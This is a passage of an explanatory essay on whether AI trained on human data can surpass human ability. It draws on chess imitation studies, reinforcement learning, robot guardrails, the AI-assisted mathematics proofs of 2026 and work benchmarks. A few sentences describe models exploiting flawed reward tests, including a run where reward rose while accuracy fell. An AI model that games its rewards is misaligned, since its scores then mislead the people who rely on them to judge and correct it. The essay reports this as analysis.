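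AlphaFold has also become less specialized. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This version did better than tools made specifically for several of these problems, including programs that predict how a drug fits into a protein. The broader system probably did better because the same physical rules apply to all these molecules. It is still far narrower than a language model.

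## Whether a system can outperform the people it learned from

AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of proteins, but language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Even if being general didn't make such a model worse at individual tasks, learning from people might keep it near the human level, because a model that only copies people has no obvious way to become better than them.

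### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace raised a version of this worry in the 1840s, when she described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that holds for all machines, a machine's ability is limited by its makers' knowledge.

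Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him. He thought his opponents assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. A programmer knows every rule in a program but usually hasn't worked out what the rules lead to. Turing had written a short program that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers from its earlier outputs.

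The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace's* points out that this reply treats surprising someone as if it were the same as originating something. A coin toss can surprise people without originating anything. Turing gave a better answer when he proposed machines that learn. He suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so it could learn to do things that nobody knew how to order it to do.

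In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by adding up weighted features, such as how many pieces each side had. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the piece count. The program used 16 of them at a time and set their weights itself.

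The program learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha compared its score for each position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the position turned out better than it had seemed, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favor. Beta kept its weights fixed during a game and took over Alpha's whenever Alpha won. If Alpha failed to win three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically, in case it was stuck.

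Samuel couldn't have told the program which weights to use, because he didn't know the right ones, but he did choose its goal. He pointed out that if he had reversed the sign on the piece count, the program would have learned to give its pieces away, and would have kept getting better at it. The program also didn't have to play very well to beat Samuel. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail.

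The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought learning machines like this one refuted the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argued that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Samuel disagreed. He wrote in Science later that year that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, and that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's. Both men had a point, since Samuel supplied the program's goal but not its playing strength, though only the strength matters for whether there is a ceiling on ability.

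The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a different reason for doubt in a 2021 New Yorker essay on why computers won't make themselves smarter. In a passage quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective, he observes that many people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them has raised another person's IQ from 70 to 100 or made an animal more intelligent. Hoel was skeptical of superintelligence when he quoted this, but he didn't find the argument convincing.

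To make another mind cleverer, people need a way to change it as well as cleverness of their own. Nobody knows how to rewire an animal's brain or double its size, but engineers can enlarge a neural network, train thousands of versions and keep the best one. Samuel was able to make a machine that played checkers better than he did because he could change how it worked.

### Why copying seems to have a limit

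Samuel's program learned from the results of its games, but a language model begins by imitating people, learning to predict what they would write next. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask whether such a model can outperform every person whose data it learned from, which they call transcendence. They first prove that a model that imitates these people exactly cannot outperform all of them.

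Suppose k experts answer questions, and each is equally likely to answer any question. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model with unlimited data learns the average of these probabilities:

f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

A model that answers with these probabilities does exactly as well as someone who picks an expert at random for each question and repeats that expert's answer. If one expert is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the model is right 70 percent of the time. Its score is always the average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's.

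But users can make a model favor its most likely answers by lowering a setting called the temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the model picks the more likely one 69 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 98 percent at 0.1. Near zero, it almost always gives the most likely answer. Because the probabilities reflect how often the experts give each answer, this amounts to a vote among them.

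A majority vote can be more accurate than any of the voters. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. With three voters, there is a 21.6 percent chance that all are right and a 43.2 percent chance that exactly two are, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

| Number of voters | Each right 60%, independent mistakes | Each right 60%, identical mistakes | Each right 40%, independent mistakes |
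|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 60% | 24.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | 60% | about 2% |

Voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistakes, and with only two possible answers, it makes matters worse when most people are wrong. With more than two, the right answer only has to be the most common. If 40 percent of experts give the right answer and the rest divide evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer wins easily.

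A system can outperform its teacher even when it learns from only one person. A player who picks the best of ten possible moves 70 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random from all ten, would make the best move 73 percent of the time, because a random pick is sometimes the best one. A model that always makes her most common move in each position would make the best move every time. It would outperform her without knowing anything more about the game, because it leaves out her random moves.

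### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess to predict the next character. They didn't tell the models the rules or show them a board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another by players up to 1300, and a third by players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against a standard chess program at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

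At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may make reasonable moves for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder gets few votes and the sensible move gets the most.

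The diversity of mistakes would also explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety in the data with stronger players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who often slips, but that a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who often slips. Players rated 1500 tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and a vote can't supply knowledge that all the voters lack. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

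The experiment shows that an imitator can beat its teachers, but a rating of 1500 is still an ordinary amateur level. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Selecting and combining what people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can surpass the experts it imitates. In "skill selection", the model learns which experts to follow on each subject. In "skill generalization", it combines facts from different experts, none of whom knows them all.

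To test all three, they invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could know them already. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about these facts, and some of what they wrote was false. In the denoising test, each expert's false beliefs were random. When every expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts got more than 80 percent right at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

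Real people often share misconceptions, so their mistakes don't cancel out. If most people believe the same myth about the law, they will outvote the lawyers. A model can still learn the truth if lawyers write about law much more than other people do. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well an expert would answer a question, g is the chance that a given answer in the training data came from that expert, and E is the average over the test questions. The formula requires that experts who know more about a question tend to write more about it. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, but the model still reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts. The model did better when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

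Skill selection probably explains much of the breadth of today's chatbots, which can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. It could produce a system that performs like a good professional in every field, which no person does. But in each field the system would know only what some specialist already knows.

Combining knowledge was harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that joined two facts known to different experts, like "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?" The model had learned nearly all the separate facts and had seen 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It still got 34 percent of the new questions right, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording in the training data raised this to 37 percent. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact before answering raised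 it to more than 60 percent, because it could then look up one fact at a time.

The model was small, so the result is weak evidence of what the largest models can combine. But it shows that an imitator can answer some questions that none of its teachers could, and that storing everyone's knowledge is much easier than combining it. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover discovering skills that none of the experts has.

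### Learning from results

A system that learns from results can discover such skills. Turing described learning as a search for behavior that satisfies the teacher "or some other criterion", and in a game that criterion can be winning.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero took this idea much further than Samuel had. It began in 2017 with the rules and random moves, studied no human games, and improved by playing against itself. Moves that led to wins became more likely, and its opponent grew stronger as it did. AlphaZero also learned how to evaluate a position, instead of relying on features its makers had chosen. Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed Stockfish, the previous world champion chess program. Human chess ability could not limit AlphaZero, because it had not learned from human players. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero was a general method for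 producing specialists rather than a general mind.

Language models can learn in a similar way from problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries to solve a problem, the program runs a test or compares the answer with the correct one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts it with training a model to imitate good examples and with training it on scores from another model that has learned people's preferences. OpenAI's o3, which matched gold medalists at the programming olympiad, was trained partly by reinforcement learning.

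In one common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, earning 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so training strengthens each success by 0.75 and weakens each failure by 0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem has only about an 8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The method therefore works badly on problems far beyond the model's ability, so companies usually begin with imitation.

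Reinforcement learning (RL) may only make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Verma titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". Even if this is right, the training could still let a model outperform people. If a model could prove a theorem that no mathematician has proved, but only once in a thousand attempts, training it to succeed every time would be a large advance. Repeated sharpening can also add up, as it did for AlphaZero, which started with random moves.

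*Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026) compared imitation with learning from results in a programming model with 7 billion parameters. One version of the model learned to imitate programs that three stronger models had written and that had passed hidden tests. Another version tried to solve problems itself and earned a reward for the share of tests its programs passed. Kim then gave both versions 68 contest problems that neither had seen in training.

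| Training | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 4 | 5.9% |
| Imitating the stronger models | 2 | 2.9% |
| Learning from results, 200 steps | 5 | 7.4% |
| Learning from results, best point in a 1,000-step run | 6 | 8.8% |
| Learning from results, end of that run | 5 | 7.4% |

A difference of one or two problems could easily be luck, so this is weak evidence that learning from results works better. Imitation also lowered the score on 150 easier problems, from 76.7 to 72.7 percent. A larger student got worse too, whichever of the three models it imitated. Kim suggests that imitation teaches style, which a competent student already has.

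The student didn't outperform its teachers, though. The teachers solved 50 to 69 percent of a separate set of contest problems of similar difficulty. Kim's experiment is about improving a student that no longer gains from copying, not about making one that beats its teachers.

### Robots whose operators can't do the task

People can sometimes teach a task that they can't do themselves, because they know what goes wrong. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) studied three tasks that people almost always failed when controlling a robot through a virtual-reality headset. In one, the robot had to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any.

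An AI coding program read a description of each job and wrote "guardrails", rules that corrected risky commands before they reached the robot. For example, the rules kept the robot's two hands level while it carried the plate. The program revised the rules after studying recordings of each round of attempts. With this help the operators could finally produce good demonstrations, and the robot learned to imitate them. The table gives success rates over ten attempts.

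| Job | Operator without guardrails | Operator with guardrails | Trained robot with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a plate of tomatoes | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Pass a marker between hands and stand it upright | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Pour wine into a glass | 0% | 90% | 60% |

The robot did far better than its unaided operators, but no better than operators who had the same guardrails. Without the guardrails, the same trained robot succeeded 0, 40 and 40 percent of the time. Song and colleagues therefore show how an imitator can overcome its teachers' clumsiness when someone or something can identify the mistakes. Their robot didn't learn by being rewarded for success. The percentages are rough because they come from only ten attempts per job.

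### Where nobody can tell a better answer from a worse one

Turing gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A programmer who knows what counts as a right answer can write a test for it without knowing the answer. A computer that tries every number will then find 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81.

Every method of outperforming human teachers needs some way to separate better answers from worse ones. In a vote, the experts' answers have to favor the truth. When a system learns from results, someone or something must be able to tell which answer is better, which is much easier for some tasks than for others.

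| Task | What identifies a better answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules of the game | Almost none |
| Mathematical proof | A proof-checking program | Someone has to state the theorem correctly |
| Programming | Automatic tests | Tests can miss errors or reject good programs |
| Forecasting | What happens | It may take months or years to find out |
| Choosing a research project | Experts' judgment, and eventually the results | Experts disagree, and most projects that they reject never happen |

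Mathematics is well suited to this kind of training, and AI has already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. AI models are still worse than experts at judging research proposals, a task poorly suited to such training.

A bad test can be worse than none, because a model trained on it will learn to exploit its flaws. In one of Verma's training runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. In 1960, Wiener warned that a machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the scoring rules didn't match what people wanted. He also noted that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it has finished, when their criticism comes too late.

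When no program can check a model's answers, people have to judge them, so the model is limited by what people can recognize rather than what they can do. The difference can be large, since many people who could never write a great novel can tell one from a bad one. Pooling verdicts also helps when judges make independent mistakes, as in the voting example. But if the judges all prefer answers that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident, and collecting more verdicts won't correct this.

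Verdicts also carry little information. Turing noted that the information a pupil gets from rewards and punishments alone can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Each carries at most one bit, and a random letter carries 4.7 bits, so learning 1,000 random letters this way would take at least 4,700 verdicts. A pupil who can read could copy the letters instead. If an expert needs a day to judge each answer, learning from verdicts alone would be impractically slow.

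A ceiling near human ability is most plausible for tasks that people have to judge and in which they can't recognize work much better than their own. Moral philosophy may be one of them. If a model produced a sounder ethical theory than any philosopher's, the people judging it might rate it poorly because they disagreed with it, and training would then make the model less likely to produce such theories.

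## Whether AI performance levels off at human level

The two views predict different patterns in test scores. If general AI has a human-level ceiling, its scores should rise quickly while it is worse than people, slow down as it catches up, and then stay near the human score even as developers add computing power. Without such a ceiling, progress might still slow down, but at a different point for each task, sometimes below the human level and sometimes far above it.

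Slow progress alone doesn't favor either view. In an essay in The Technium, Kelly says he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI's abilities, like its resources, were growing exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so AI climbs one level at a time. AI that improves at a steady pace will still pass people if nothing stops it.

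### Tests that top out

Scores on many tests would level off whether or not AI ability has a ceiling, because nobody can score more than 100 percent. Epoch AI's formula for a model's expected score shows this effect. Suppose a test has a steepness of 0.1 and the model's capability rises by 20 points at a time.

| Capability minus the test's difficulty | Expected score | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
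| −10 | 27% | |
| 10 | 73% | 46 points |
| 30 | 95% | 22 points |
| 50 | 99% | 4 points |

The model improves by the same amount at every step, but anyone who looked only at its scores would think it had stalled.

If people wrote the answer key, their mistakes lower the limit further. Suppose the key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a system's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If the system gives the true answer with probability a, it agrees with the key with probability

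0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a

If 5 percent of a test's answer key is wrong, a system that is right 90 percent of the time scores about 86 percent, and one that is always right scores 95 percent. A system that repeated the key's mistakes would score 100 percent, beating the system that is always right. Such a test can show that AI has caught up with the people who wrote it, but not that AI has passed them.

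On other tasks AI could exceed the human level, because people can recognize a better result without having produced it themselves. Examples of such results are a win at chess, a forecast that comes true and a proof that a computer can check. In forecasting, AI has so far only matched the best people. In mathematics it went much further in 2026.

### The mathematics of late 2026

Mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. In four of the best-known cases, people contributed very different amounts.

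Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis says where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib organizations, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct a day later.

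Alpöge chose the approach. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he replaced the technique with a series of linked transformations, and Claude determined how many were needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was using an internal version of Claude.

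This proof therefore shows what an excellent mathematician and an AI model can do together. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see it as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. A person may also be able to solve the problem without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo was writing without AI and had not finished when Alpöge announced his proof.

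The model did more of the work on the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions, and operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind keeps the points of some flat slice of the space within that slice, not counting the zero point and the whole space. On December 2, Anthropic published an operator that has no such slice. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method, which joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces and adds small disturbances so that the result approaches an operator on an infinite-dimensional space.

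Anthropic credits this result to an internal Claude research model and says its researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. The auditing site Go Check Yourself (GCY) ran the Lean version through three proof checkers. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) also confirms that the statement in the code matches the original problem, which a proof checker can't establish by itself.

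The Unique Games Conjecture is about coloring the points of a network. Each link has a rule under which the color at one end determines the color at the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even when some coloring obeys nearly all the rules, finding one that obeys just a small share of them is "NP-hard", which almost certainly means that no fast method can always do it. By 2018 he and four colleagues had come about halfway to a proof, according to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018).

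OpenAI released a full proof on October 6, 2026, along with hundreds of other results from the same internal model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours of computing. The prompt included an instruction to solve the problem even if it was open. People had posed the questions and built the theory around them but did little to guide the search. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

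On December 4, OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any four-dimensional space with the basic shape of a sphere can be turned into the standard sphere without creases or corners. John Milnor had found exceptions in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody knew whether there were any in four. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) reports that the papers list an unreleased OpenAI model as author. One paper uses a calculation that Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s to tell the new spaces apart from the standard sphere. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford University says the proof contains new ideas and builds partly on his own work, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026).

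### What the proofs show about general systems

The compromise view is about generalists, so it matters whether these models can do anything besides mathematics. Claude is a general-purpose language model, but outsiders can't test its internal versions or OpenAI's internal model on other tasks.

Released models provide better evidence. In August, OpenAI published ten new results from an internal version of Astra, its next major general model. One settled a central question in algebra by showing that "non-sofic" groups exist. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that two models already on sale, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, have since proved the same result in their ordinary chat windows. These chatbots also translate, write and program.

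Knowing many fields even seems to have helped an AI solve one problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had thought too remote from the problem to be much use. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says that to find the answer, a person would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving the problem into number theory, and a good knowledge of one specialized part of that theory. He credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and a very wide knowledge of techniques.

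Hoel doubted that the May result showed models getting smarter. He argued in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* that such a claim needs controls, because a company that tries many open problems may find one that is unusually easy for a machine. A mathematician had already got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use, to reproduce the result. Hoel's objection to drawing conclusions from a single proof is fair, and it also applies to the October release, since the model failed on most of the 4,000 problems. It doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, people had named that problem in advance, more often than any other, as the sign of a very capable AI.

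AI, sometimes with a person's help, has solved problems that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve. A chess model can beat the amateurs it learned from because their errors cancel out, but that doesn't explain these solutions, because the training data contained no correct answers to the problems. Still, solving problems is only part of a mathematician's work, and mathematics is only one field. Understanding AI suggests that AI might struggle to plan a wedding even if it can solve the hardest mathematical problems.

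The evidence from physics is mixed. After hearing confident experts say that language models were close to a ceiling, Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a calculation in particle theory that physicists knew how to do in principle but that seemed too large to carry out. Claude did it within about a month, he reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). But according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

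### Work that AI still does worse than people

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often judges found the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reached about 21 percent.

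The human level on this scale is below 100 percent. Two equally good professionals doing the same projects would each match or beat the other at least half the time, and more often if the judges rated many results equal. Fable 5.2 is therefore still below the professionals, though by less than 41.3 percent suggests. It is also being compared with specialists, since a different kind of professional may have done each project, and few people could match professionals in so many lines of work. The index can't measure how far a system exceeds people, because a result slightly better than the professional's counts the same as a far better one.

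Epoch AI set a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

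These weaknesses are informative because they concern judgment, which proof checkers don't test. But the models were compared with one organization's expectations, which most people would also fail to meet. An average adult without training in AI research might well score lower than either model.

Baig, Joren and Benton also test judgment in *TASTE* (2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. The model's score is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 25. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below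 it.

The human figure of 77 percent shows that people often disagree with the experts too. A model with better judgment than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and lose points for it. But such disagreements can't explain scores near chance unless the experts' own choices are close to random.

Ordinary people probably have their clearest advantage in physical tasks around the home. Even with its guardrails, the robot that Song, Mittal and Jain trained to carry tomatoes and pour wine failed in three or four of every ten attempts. The relevant comparison is with adults using their own hands, most of whom would rarely fail at either job. The robot had also practiced these particular jobs, so a robot that had to do all the housework would face a harder test.

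### How to read a plateau

A weakness like these is evidence for a human-level ceiling only if three conditions hold. The test must allow scores above the human score. Progress must stop close to the human score, since a system stuck far below it has some other problem. And the scores must stay there while computing power, data and training methods keep improving. Even then, the result would apply to only one task. A ceiling on general AI would require the same pattern across most of what people do.

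Number theory shows why it matters whether a weakness in AI models lasts. On an Epoch AI podcast in January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that in algebraic geometry and number theory "the models are just not that good". In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it improved a related result. The same month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In October, Terence Tao guessed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but one came about five weeks later.

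Litt's description was a good account of the models of the time, but it was a poor guide to their limits, and The Algorithmic Bridge says it was obsolete by May. Other weaknesses may not all disappear as quickly, because developers have nothing like a proof checker for training a model to choose a research project or plan a wedding.

On the Remote Labor Index, scores are still below the human level and rising fast, so it's too early to tell whether progress will slow near that level. The *TASTE* results look more like a plateau because newer models did no better than older ones, but the scores are near chance instead of near 77 percent. Models seem to lack something that experts have, rather than having matched experts and then stalled. Three months is also a short time in which to judge a weakness permanent.

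Forecasting currently best fits the idea that AI performance levels off at human level, because AI matched the best human forecasters in 2026 and has not clearly surpassed them. But its scores have been near the human level for only a few months, and they would look the same at this stage if AI were going to surpass people.

### Whether an uneven mind exceeds people

An AI system might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but be unable to choose between two research proposals. Such a system is hard to place on a scale from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it a "strange intelligence", meaning that it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities and, even in its best areas, sometimes makes mistakes that few people would make. They contrast it with "familiar intelligence", which resembles human intelligence.

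They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems with this mixture of abilities "savant systems". Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. A chatbot would have to get worse at some things to match a normal person's pattern of abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any overall score for such a mind is arbitrary. Suppose an average person scores 100 in each of three areas, and an AI scores 300 in mathematics, 80 in office work and 20 in housework. The AI's ordinary average is 133, higher than the person's 100. But if we multiply the three scores and take the cube root, which penalizes weak areas more heavily, the AI gets 78 and the person still gets 100. Neither method is the correct one, so there is no fact about which of the two is smarter overall.

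But we can still say whether AI exceeds people once we define what we mean. However we score it, the AI in this example is better than the average person at mathematics and worse at housework. Real systems are also uneven, so the answer for them depends on which tasks we count and whom we compare them with. If we count only work done on a computer, today's best models probably beat the average adult at most tasks, since few adults could match professionals on two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects. Epoch AI's results show that these models don't beat the best expert at each task.

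Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against drawing conclusions from a single result. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that people don't notice but that make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this doesn't prove such programs understand nothing, as critics have claimed, because people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI has the broad abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

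This is right as a rule for judging ability, but odd mistakes matter more when a job has many steps. If a system does each of ten steps correctly 95 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it will get only about 60 percent of jobs right. An AI could therefore be better than a professional at most parts of a project and still deliver worse work.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different underlying design. If they are right, Kelly's prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better", which was about AI, will continue to hold. It has held so far, since an average person can carry a plate across a room more reliably than the robot in Song and colleagues' experiments. Kelly's 2017 remark about physical machines, that no single one outdoes an average person at everything, is also still true at the end of 2026.

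Both statements remain true as long as humans keep one advantage, however far ahead machines are elsewhere, so the fact that they still hold is not evidence of a ceiling. Kelly made a claim that is easier to disprove when he wrote that a general-purpose mind would do many things passably but "none of them very well". That claim has already turned out to be wrong, because chatbots have proved that non-sofic groups exist.
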